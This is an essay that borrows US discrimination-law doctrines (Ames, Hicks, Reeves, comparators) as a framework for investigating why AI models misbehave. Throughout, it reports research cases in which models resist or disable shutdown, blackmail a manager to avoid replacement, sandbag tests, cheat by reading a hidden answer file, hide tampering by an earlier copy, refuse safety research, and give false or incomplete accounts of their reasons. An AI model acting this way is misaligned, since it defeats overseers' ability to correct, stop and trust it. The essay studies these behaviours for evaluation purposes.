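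### *Ames* and the dispute over the framework

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services. In 2019 she applied for a management job, but the agency gave it to a lesbian woman. Her supervisors then demoted her to a secretarial post with a large pay cut, and the agency gave her old job to a gay man. Lower courts dismissed her case because she belonged to a majority group. In addition to the usual prima facie case, the Sixth Circuit required majority-group plaintiffs to show "background circumstances" suggesting that theirs was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority".

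In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement. Title VII protects "any individual", so courts may not demand more evidence from some plaintiffs because of their group. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) notes that courts can still consider evidence about background circumstances, as long as they do not require it from only one group.

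The rejected rule was in effect a rule about prior probabilities. Its supporters thought discrimination against majorities was unusual, so they wanted more evidence before inferring it. The Court rejected the rule because the statute protects every individual equally, and did not need to decide how common such discrimination is. That reason doesn't apply to model forensics, because no model has a right to the same starting presumption as every other model. An evaluator who knows that a model often misreads instructions should use that knowledge.

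Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the result but criticized the three-step framework itself. He wrote that it has no basis in the text of Title VII and that the Court has never required anyone to use it. The Court designed it for trials before a judge, but lower courts now mostly use it at *summary judgment*, where a judge can end a case before trial if there is no genuine dispute about an important fact. A plaintiff needs only to show such a dispute to get past that stage, but the framework is worded in terms of proof by a preponderance of the evidence. Thomas also objected that it handles mixed motives badly, forces judges to sort evidence into direct and circumstantial, and has confused courts for fifty years.

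The full Court has so far declined to take up the question. In January 2026 it refused, without comment or dissent, to hear *Licinio v. New York*, a challenge to the framework (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking summary judgment in employment discrimination litigation*, 2026). It turned away another challenge in May and the case of a Black career counsellor in the autumn (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). The framework therefore survives, but its role varies from court to court. According to Woods Rogers, the Fifth Circuit decided in *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District* that its version was flexible enough to survive *Ames*, and it still requires evidence about comparators.

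Some of Thomas's objections concern only American civil procedure, but others would apply to any checklist for inferring intent, including one for models. A checklist can lead its users to ignore evidence that doesn't fit it, and to conclude that there was no bad motive just because they found one good reason.

### Elimination applied to a model

A developer investigating a deleted monitor can begin as Green did, by ruling out the most common innocent reasons. For a model these differ from an employer's:

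- Inability: the agent may not have known what the file was for. The evaluator can ask it about the file in a separate, harmless setting.
- Ambiguous instructions: an order to remove unused files might seem to cover a monitor that had not run for a week. The evaluator can state the limits plainly and run the agent again.
- A broken environment: if the monitor crashed whenever the agent tried to save its work, deleting it may have looked like the only way to finish. The evaluator can fix the crash.
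- A suspected trick: the agent may have taken the file for a trap, a puzzle or an attack by a third party. The evaluator can remove whatever looked artificial, but has to guess what looked artificial to the model.

Most of these checks involve rerunning the incident with one thing changed, which was impossible in Green's case because he could not apply again without having blocked the road. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that for a rerun, the developer must have saved the transcript and a snapshot of the files, and that an exact repeat may still be impossible if the agent was using live outside services.

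Test designers can rule out some innocent explanations for a model's harmful behaviour before running a test. The same researchers recommend tests in which the user's wishes are clear, the model has a legitimate way to do the task, nothing in the prompt nudges it towards the bad act, and the setting resembles real use.

Elimination can also wrongly clear a model. A model that is *sandbagging*, or deliberately scoring below its ability, will appear to lack an ability it has. And a capable model with a harmful goal is likely to act where an innocent explanation is available. An evaluator who clears the model whenever such an explanation exists would miss those cases. The innocent explanation may not be the real one, just as the good reason Green's employer had may not have been its real reason.

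### Ten alarming behaviours

These are the ten cases for which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports what the researchers call benign explanations.

| What the model did | What the investigation pointed to |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results | It took planted text for a prompt injection |
| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research | They may have taken the requests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules |
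| Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions | An overzealous drive to finish the user's task |
| Models facing deletion blackmailed people | A line in the prompt encouraged drastic action |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in tests | It often saw the setting as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences |
| Models disabled a mechanism for shutting them down | Confusion over which instruction came first |
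| Gemini models took the very action a test was looking for | They recognised the test and chose the action on purpose |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool | The tool was corrupted, and the instructions did not cover that |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its practice problems into its solution | Poor judgement |
| DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a mathematics test | It read the documentation as an instruction to do so |

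In four of the ten cases, the model interpreted the setting in a way its testers did not expect, such as that it was under attack or in a game. In another four, something in the prompt or documentation was unclear, conflicting or suggestive. The other two are Mythos Preview's overzealousness and Kimi's poor judgement. None is a clear case of a model being unable to do its task. An evaluator who checked only for inability would not have cleared any of these models, and might have concluded that they all had harmful goals.

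This list uses "benign" broadly. The Gemini models that recognised a test knew which action it was meant to catch, and took it anyway. If they believed that the testers wanted them to, this was a misunderstanding. If they thought that nothing was at stake, we can infer little from this about how they would behave when they mistake a real situation for a test. Mythos Preview's near-recklessness is not an innocent mistake either. A developer might have good reason to restrict all of these models even though none of them was plotting against it.

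Some of the explanations are less certain than others. The researchers asked Kimi to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5, a much older model, better at mathematics in general, and gave it a set of practice problems for checking progress. Kimi often wrote the practice problems into the prompt, which raises the score on those problems without improving anything else. It stopped when the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was running this risk. They concluded that it had shown poor judgement and was not knowingly gaming the score. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to keep a written record of the cheating, so the result fits both explanations. For the Claude refusals, Anthropic investigated similar cases in a later model and found only that the model "may be" seeing a jailbreak.

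The researchers picked ten cases that had turned out benign, in order to persuade readers that alarming behaviour often does. They did not count the results of every investigated incident or say how many investigations found something other than a benign explanation, so nobody can use the list to estimate how often a harmful act reflects a goal. At least two of the ten cases, Kimi's and DeepSeek R1's, come from the researchers' own work. Many are artificial tests, which may confuse models more often than ordinary use does. The researchers do say that close investigation has largely led to benign explanations, but this is their impression of the literature.

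The list shows that innocent explanations for models' harmful output are varied and hard to foresee. Someone drawing up a checklist from experience with human employees would include unclear instructions, but probably not the possibility that an assistant fabricates search results because it thinks the real ones are an attack.

### Why the *Furnco* presumption does not carry over

Elimination works as well for models as for employers, and in some ways better, because evaluators can run experiments. But ruling out the known innocent causes may not justify presuming that a model had a harmful goal. Suppose we change the earlier invented numbers so that, out of 100 harmful acts by agents, 85 come from the four causes in the checklist, 12 from innocent causes that nobody has thought of, and 3 from a harmful goal. Ruling out the checklist leaves 15 acts, of which 3 come from a harmful goal, so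 the probability of one rises from 3% to 20%. That is almost a sevenfold increase, the same as in the employment example, but a harmful goal is still much less likely than not.

The main objection to borrowing the presumption is that nobody knows the true figures. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on judges' experience of people at work, which usually lets them tell when there are no more plausible reasons to consider. Evaluators have had only a few years with language models, and each new version may behave differently. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that models' motives may involve concepts alien to humans.

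The Court also assumed that people in business act for reasons. Models may also take nonsensical actions that further no goal, so an evaluator who ruled out every sensible reason for an action would still have two possible explanations, malice and nonsense.

Another difference is who supplies the missing explanation. An employer generally knows why it rejected somebody, and will lose money and reputation if it keeps an innocent reason to itself. Its silence is therefore some evidence that it had no such reason, which helps to justify the light burden on the plaintiff. If the prima facie case leaves out an innocent reason, as it did with Green, the employer will normally point it out. With a model, an act may remain unexplained only because nobody has found the explanation yet. Somebody has to look for it, and the developer may want to find an innocent one.

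Such a presumption could become reasonable later if developers investigated a random sample of a model's harmful acts, recorded every outcome, and found that most of the acts left after eliminating other explanations came from a harmful goal. An evaluator could then presume the same about the next such act. The presumption would hold only for that model in similar settings, and evaluators would need to check it again after further training. The ten cases cannot support such a presumption because the researchers selected them by outcome.

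Until such records exist, an evaluator who has ruled out the usual innocent causes has good reason to keep investigating, and perhaps to restrict the model in the meantime, but not to conclude that it had a harmful goal. A court at the same point would ask the employer for its reason. A developer can ask the model why it produced the output, but cannot assume that the model can report the cause accurately.

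## Self-reports: the reasons a model gives for its actions

In a discrimination case, the plaintiff tries to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Evaluators can test a model's explanation in a similar way, and with a reasoning model they can also compare the explanation with the chain of thought that preceded it. American courts have worked out what a false reason proves, but their answer assumes something about people that may not be true of models.

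### How plaintiffs expose a pretext

The most direct way to show pretext is to show that the reason is untrue, for instance with attendance records that contradict a dismissal for absence. A reason that changes is also suspect. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), a jury selection case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated shifts in prosecutors' main reasons for excluding a Black prospective juror as a sign of pretext. An employer may also apply its reason to one person and not to others, so the Court told Green to look for white employees who had kept their jobs after comparable acts. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a zoning case, the Court noted that skipping the normal procedure can be evidence of an improper purpose.

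An evaluator can look for the same signs in a model. Suppose the coding agent that deleted its monitor says the file was unused. The logs may show that the file was in use, or the agent may give a different explanation when asked again. It may have left other unused files alone, or deleted this one without asking when it normally asks first. A changed explanation is probably the weakest of these signs, because developers usually run models with some randomness, which can produce different answers to the same question. Before relying on a changed explanation, an evaluator would have to find out how much the model's explanations of harmless actions vary.

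### What a false reason proves in court

Melvin Hicks, a Black man, became a shift commander in 1980 at St. Mary's Honor Center, a halfway house run by the state of Missouri. In 1984 the state changed much of the management, and Hicks got a new boss. Within months his employer had disciplined, demoted and dismissed him, citing repeated and serious rule violations. The trial judge did not believe this explanation, because other employees had committed equally serious or worse violations without punishment and the new boss had provoked the quarrel that led to the dismissal. But the judge decided that Hicks had proved a "crusade to terminate him", but not that the motive was race rather than personal dislike.

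In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, by five votes to four, an appeals court's ruling that Hicks had to win once the judge had rejected his employer's reasons. The Court held that a judge or jury that disbelieves the employer's reasons may find intentional discrimination based on that disbelief and the prima facie case, but does not have to. The dissenters objected that this helps employers who give false evidence in court. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that Title VII punishes discrimination, not perjury.

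Some lower courts then overcorrected by demanding further proof of discrimination from plaintiffs who had already discredited the employer's reason. *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000) corrected this. The company fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, and said he had kept poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a senior manager had told him he was too old for his job. A jury believed him, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Reeves. A prima facie case and enough evidence that the employer's reason is false will usually let a jury find discrimination, but they may not be enough if, for example, the record conclusively shows some other innocent reason.

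An employer may give several reasons for its action. In *Combs v. Plantation Patterns* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit defended its rule that a plaintiff with a prima facie case can have a factfinder decide the matter if the evidence could discredit *all* the employer's stated reasons.

The Court in *Reeves* gave two grounds for inferring discrimination from an employer's false explanation. First, factfinders may generally treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. Second, the employer is in the best position to give its actual reason, so once its stated reason is ruled out, discrimination may well be the most likely explanation left. Both grounds depend on the employer knowing why it acted.

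### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models acknowledge relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models still mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

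Hiring experiments are closer to real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as the candidate's name, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

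Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned the signal. Some of those decisions may have flipped by chance, since a model can decide differently on the same input, but chance alone would not explain why the same groups were consistently favoured. In four open models, the researchers edited the internal activations to neutralise the difference between the groups, and the gap in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point. This suggests that the models' internal representations of race and sex affected their decisions.

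In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe something very close to a pretext. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the second, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. The ratio cannot explain the different decisions, because it was the same for both applicants, and neither response cited religion. Any single pair may have flipped by chance, but across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped.

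The researchers ran similar tests on seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model proposed factors that might matter, and the researchers kept those that shifted decisions significantly but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. As a check, they instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the method caught 85% of them. In the main tests, every unmentioned effect of sex favoured women and every unmentioned effect of race favoured minorities. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models that answered only "yes" or "no", found that the direction of bias had reversed between model generations. An evaluator who relies on experience with human employers or older models may therefore be wrong about which group an unmentioned bias favours.

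Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, its responses sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in their favour, but in lending they called such details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts a disclaimer like that as a mention, so a response that falsely denies using a factor could be counted as being open about it.

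Arcuschin and colleagues also compared a reasoning model with a related model without the reasoning training, and found that the two mentioned the tested factors at nearly the same rate. The improvement Chua and Evans reported may therefore not extend to subtler influences. A hint about the answer is easy to notice and mention, while a name on a résumé may shift a decision without being discussed in the reasoning.

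### When a model gives many reasons

Aditya and Gerson studied a model that did give reasons for its actions, but a lot of them. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, had to improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the company's main client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email.

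The researchers then weakened one possible motive at a time. When they replaced the surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, the rate of warnings fell to 35%. When they stated that investors faced no financial risk, it fell only to 54%. They also required the model to record its reasons whenever it changed the email and had another model classify these notes. Protecting investors appeared in 100% of the notes and legal compliance in 97% (elsewhere the post gives 97% and 96%). Ethical concerns, whose removal had the largest effect, appeared in only 84%.

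The notes had some value, because the stated reasons changed with the facts. After the switch to vehicles, human rights disappeared from the notes, and ethical reasons fell from 84% to 26%. When the model had to rank its motives instead of listing them, it usually put human rights first, which fits the experiment. An evaluator who wants to know which motive mattered most should probably ask for a ranking, since a model can truthfully endorse five motives without revealing how much each one mattered.

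The evidence that the model overstated its concern for investors is also weaker than it first seems. In another test, the researchers kept the surveillance and changed who would receive the email. The model gave a warning in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, in 29% when it went to a reporter and in 11% when it went to landlords. Switching from investors to landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, more than removing the ethical content did. But landlords also have less use for the information, so that switch changed more than the need to protect investors. Telling the model that investors face no financial risk does not remove the whole motive either, since they may still want to know about human rights abuses. Which motive appears strongest depends partly on how the researchers try to remove it. Kimi K2.5's stated reasons look incomplete and badly weighted, but not false.

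### Telling a lie from an error

When a stated reason is false, the model may have lied or been mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish the two by asking about the same fact under different conditions. They first pressure the model to misstate the fact, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. They then ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree with one another, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

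The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief that the model expresses consistently in its neutral answers. A model with a false belief is inaccurate but can still be honest. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no clear belief, and the researchers do not count its statement as a lie.

Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, all from early 2025 or before, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest, so an evaluator cannot assume that a capable model's false statements are lies or that its true ones show good character. The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies about whether it had lied matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. That is reassuring, although a model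 may also agree that it lied because the question suggests it.

Lying requires an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues build that intent into their scenarios but do not check for it in each answer. A model playing a spokesperson may treat the press statement as fiction it was asked to write.

A bigger difficulty for an investigator is that the method works only when neutral questions can bring out what the model believes about a fact. An investigator can ask neutrally what a file does, but asking why the model deleted it just produces another self-report. The method can therefore test only the factual part of an explanation. If the coding agent says it thought the monitor was an old log, the evaluator can show the same files to a fresh copy of the model and ask what that file is for. If the copy consistently identifies it as a monitor, the excuse becomes doubtful. It could still be true,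 because the agent may have been busy with its task and never worked out what the file was.

### Judging the same act by someone else

Another check is to ask whether the model would accept its own excuse from somebody else. Aditya and Gerson did this with Kimi K2 Thinking in an experiment where it had to guess a secret number. After each guess, a program reported whether the number was higher or lower, but the report was wrong 30% of the time. The program's source code showed where the number was stored, and in 76.8% of runs the model read that file. The more capable Kimi K2.5 did so in 6% of runs, so lack of ability does not explain the difference well.

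After runs in which the model had read the file, the researchers asked it whether doing so was a legitimate solution. It said yes about 80% of the time. They also started new conversations, in which they gave the model a transcript or a description of the task and asked about the same behaviour in the third person. In those conversations, it never called the behaviour legitimate.

This resembles the comparison that helped Hicks, whose employer punished him for things it overlooked in others. The third-person answers show that the model could recognise the shortcut as illegitimate, which counts against the idea that it did not understand the rules. They do not show that it recognised this while acting, and Aditya and Gerson caution that their questions reveal only what the model thinks on reflection. In the first-person version, the model also answers after writing a very long text, often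 hundreds of paragraphs, which may lead it to approve of what it has just done. Like a person in that position, the model may be rationalising without consciously lying.

The check would be stronger if evaluators gave the model the complete transcript in both versions and changed only whether they presented it as the model's own work.

### How much a false reason is worth

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the courts' inference fairly directly, because the researchers knew the true reason, having planted it themselves. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. The reason was either hatred of humans or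 a harmless one, that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name.

Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists without a planted reason and in 7% to 44% with one, depending on the model and the version. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often invented a different reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

Models often did not admit even the harmless reason, so they did not give false reasons only when they had something to hide. The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of answers that did not admit the hateful reason divided by the share that did not admit the harmless one.

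| Model | Admitted the hateful reason | Admitted the harmless reason | Likelihood ratio of not admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% | 2.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.5 times as likely to fail to give its true reason when that reason was hateful as when it was not. An evaluator who had thought there was a 5% chance of a bad reason would raise that to about 7% after seeing this failure, or to about 13% if the model were Qwen3-235B. The weight to give a false explanation therefore depends on the model, and for the smallest model it is almost no evidence of a bad motive.

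These ratios are rough, and the true rates may be higher because the researchers counted only clear admissions. They report asking the question after every run with a planted reason, although in some of those runs the model had listed the item anyway. A model may also avoid repeating a hateful sentence, which was never its own idea, because its developer trained it not to write such things. In the one model whose activations Hao and colleagues examined, the false explanations matched a pattern for sycophancy, or pleasing the user, more strongly than a pattern for dishonesty (correlations of up to 0.56 and 0.41). Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, but this one may have been producing an answer that would sound good.

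The inference in *Reeves* is therefore much weaker for a model, which may have no access to the true reason and has learned in training to give plausible answers to "why" questions. Even the modest rule in *Hicks*, that disbelief of an explanation permits an inference of intent, should apply to a model only if there is also evidence that it knew its explanation was false.

A false reason is still useful to an investigator because it rules out one explanation. If the monitor was in use, the agent's claim that it was unused can't explain the deletion, and the investigator has to keep looking for the cause. The developer also learns not to rely on that model's explanations elsewhere. If the model's answers to neutral questions show that it knew the reason was false, the developer has found a lie, which is a serious problem even if the original act was innocent.

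The pattern of false reasons can be more revealing than any one of them. Qwen3-235B usually reported the harmless reason and rarely reported the hateful one, so whether it reported a reason depended on how that reason would look. Suppose an agent explains its harmless deletions accurately but always gives false reasons for deleting anything related to oversight. Ordinary confabulation should affect both kinds of deletion, so it would not explain the difference. An evaluator can measure this difference by asking the agent about many actions whose causes are already known.

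### When the reasoning states a plan

Lawyers call evidence *direct* if it proves the motive without an inference, as when a manager writes that he rejected an applicant because of her race. A chain of thought can come close to being direct evidence, and it is better than an answer to a later question in one respect, because the model wrote it before acting. In the secret-number experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking raised the idea of cheating in 47.5% of its initial chains of thought, typically near the end and often with the phrase "But maybe we can cheat". Raising the idea was a very good predictor of going on to read the file. If a model calls a plan cheating beforehand and legitimate afterwards, the earlier account deserves more weight.

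When DeepSeek R1 misread its documentation, it wrote in its reasoning that it would deliberately get at least half of the mathematics test wrong. This was direct evidence that the low score was deliberate, but not that the model was misaligned. To be direct evidence of misalignment, the reasoning must also show that the model recognised that the user or developer would object. The word "cheat" suggests this but is not quite conclusive, because a model that thinks the task is a puzzle might use the word for a clever trick.

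The plan must also affect what the model does. Hao and colleagues showed with planted sentences that text in the chain of thought can change the output, but an evaluator should test this for the sentences in question. Aditya and Gerson did this with DeepSeek R1, which found a note from an earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy admitted that it had made an evaluation too easy, to prevent the use of such models in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It often reasoned that it was the same model and should act consistently with the copy. When the researchers resampled the reasoning, rejecting every sentence that relied on the identity of the note's writer, the rate fell to 33.0%, so the stated reason contributed to the behavior but did not fully account for it.

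Courts give some weight to damaging admissions because people seldom invent them. Language models are more likely to invent them, because they have learned from large amounts of fiction and may write a sinister plan when the situation resembles a story. Resampling helps here too. If the evaluator removes the sinister sentences and the model still does the same thing, those sentences probably did not cause the action.

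Reasoning that contains no plan is much weaker evidence of innocence. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a chain of thought may be more reliable on hard tasks, where the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, than on résumé screening, where it can easily produce a plausible justification. A complicated sabotage might therefore leave traces in the reasoning, but a model might delete a file without writing out a plan, because that takes only one command. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were more likely to choose honesty when they had to reason before answering. When they chose deception, the reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, and the final decision could come as a surprise. Such a chain of thought shows which considerations the model wrote down, but an evaluator has to change the situation to find out which of them affected the decision.

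## Controlled experiments: changing one feature of the situation

Employees fired for misconduct often point to a colleague who did the same thing and was not fired. In discrimination law, that colleague is a comparator, someone in the same situation except for the protected trait, whose treatment shows whether the trait mattered. The plaintiffs in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976) had an unusually good comparator. A transport company accused three workers of stealing cans of antifreeze from a shipment, fired the two who were white and kept the one who was Black. The U.S. Supreme Court let the white workers sue. Since the company had accused all three of the same theft, the theft alone could not explain why it fired only two.

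Few plaintiffs have a match that close. The colleague usually had a different boss, a cleaner record or a slightly different offence, and the employer will say that this difference was the reason for the different treatment. Courts therefore argue about how similar two people must be to count as "similarly situated". The Supreme Court has warned against requiring too close a match, saying in *McDonald* that employees need not be exactly equal in guilt, and in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), a jury selection case, that "potential jurors are not products of a set of cookie cutters". The Fifth Circuit still asks for "nearly identical" circumstances, while the Seventh Circuit applies a looser, common-sense test.

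The Eleventh Circuit requires comparators to be similar "in all material respects", a standard it adopted in *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019). Jacqueline Lewis, a Black police detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against the Taser shock that her department's training required. She pointed to two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and were given 90 days to fix the problem. The court rejected them as comparators because their cases were years apart from hers and involved different policies and physical conditions. A panel of the same court later let her case go to trial anyway, based on her evidence as a whole.

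Courts would ideally compare Lewis with a white man who is identical in every other way. No such man exists, so they must choose how similar a real employee has to be for the comparison to count. A strict standard lets an employer escape liability because no two careers are alike, while a loose one leads courts to mistake ordinary differences for discrimination.

An evaluator can give a model the same files and instructions with one feature changed, and the model will not remember the earlier run. The evaluator can repeat both versions hundreds of times and compare the rates. The résumé experiments did this by changing a candidate's name. To investigate a motive, the evaluator changes a feature that should affect the behaviour under one explanation but not under another.

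### Shutdown during a mathematics task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, gave models a list of mathematics problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the figures from Palisade's paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

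Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When Palisade then told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when Palisade added that the models should comply even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

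Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment to find out why models do this. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* considers whether the model may want to go on existing or may not know which of its two instructions takes priority. They counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately, which is stricter than Palisade's measure. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

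| What the model faced | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown in the middle of the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that this instruction overrides all others | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

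The last three versions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

The clearer instruction is weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests. The researchers also told the model to keep running the command, so they changed two things at once. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so some of its earlier "failures" were attempts to obey. More importantly, full compliance fits both explanations, because a model with a goal of surviving but a stronger goal of following explicit instructions would also have complied every time.

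Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is a better test. A model that resists in order to finish its work has no reason to resist once the work is done, but one with a survival drive still does. All three models complied. This makes a strong survival drive unlikely in them, but they could still have a mild preference for survival that obedience outweighs, as Google DeepMind accepts. The test also can't rule out rare resistance. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

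Ruling out a survival drive does not show that the model was confused. Even when plainly instructed in advance to allow shutdown, Gemini failed to comply in 16% of runs, and in some of those it tried to disable or rename the shutdown script. A reader of the DeepMind post compared this to a pupil in a mathematics quiz who hides his pen after being told to let anyone take it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's side compared it instead to an escape room, where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game and the player assumes this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning gives some support to the escape room comparison, because in 89% of those failures it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. But wondering about this doesn't mean it believed it, and in all of these runs Gemini also wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress.

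Palisade replied that it had never claimed to find a survival drive. In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish attributes the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks. The two groups agree on this but differ over how much the clearer instructions explain. Palisade had tried almost the same wording, and it did not remove the resistance in every model. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts, which it took as further proof that small differences in wording matter. But it reports no results for Grok 4, the model that resisted most in Palisade's tests, so its explanation may not apply to that model.

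Palisade also objected more generally that there are so many possible prompts that a determined researcher can find one that removes almost any bad behaviour, and another that produces it. It therefore matters how long the researcher searched. Palisade says that shutdown resistance turned up in about the second thing it tried. Still, it does not think its own results go far enough. Its *Help keep AI under human control* describes most current behavioural research as "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal less about when and why.

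Some readers of the DeepMind post found the agreed explanation alarming in itself. Staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, so a model that resists shutdown to finish a mathematics quiz is following the reasoning that safety researchers have long expected. Nanda replied that it matters whether the goal comes from the prompt or from the model. He regards the problem as much more tractable if developers can add a sentence saying that shutdown always comes first, and the model obeys it. His critics doubted that anyone could write such a sentence for every harmful shortcut. The experiment tested only whether a drive to complete tasks caused the resistance, so it could not settle their disagreement about how dangerous that drive is.

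### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In another test, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a manager is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* found that models from several developers blackmailed the manager to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version. The paper tested 16 models across several scenarios and reported that they acknowledged the ethical objections in their reasoning but went ahead anyway.

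*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed one sentence from the prompt. That sentence told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to go on pursuing its goals.

This is strong evidence that the line helped to cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence that the blackmail was innocent. The line does not mention blackmail or suggest that the company would approve of it. A model that recognises that an act is wrong and commits it after such a nudge has still, in the sense used here, knowingly gone against what its user wanted. Similarly, if an employee starts stealing after a colleague remarks on how badly the firm pays, the remark explains the timing but does not show that the employee misunderstood the rules.

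In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes a similar informal test by Wyatt Walls and two reactions to it. One was that the line obviously hints at self-preservation, so the result means little. The other was that real prompts are often badly written, so a model that can resort to blackmail because of a stray sentence is dangerous whatever its motives. Both can be right. Developers can learn from the edit which prompts to avoid, but the remaining 18% shows that avoiding this one is not enough.

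If deleting the line reduces blackmail, that result does not show what the model was trying to do. The line might have triggered a goal of survival, or it might have made the scene resemble a story in which a cornered machine fights back, which the model then continued. Deleting the line should reduce blackmail in either case.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used the chain of thought to study the motive for blackmail. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four openly available models, none of them a Claude model. They then resampled 100 times from just before each sentence. Models often write the same idea again a few lines later, so the researchers kept removing it until it did not return. For each kind of sentence, they measured how many removals this took and how much the outcome changed once the idea was gone.

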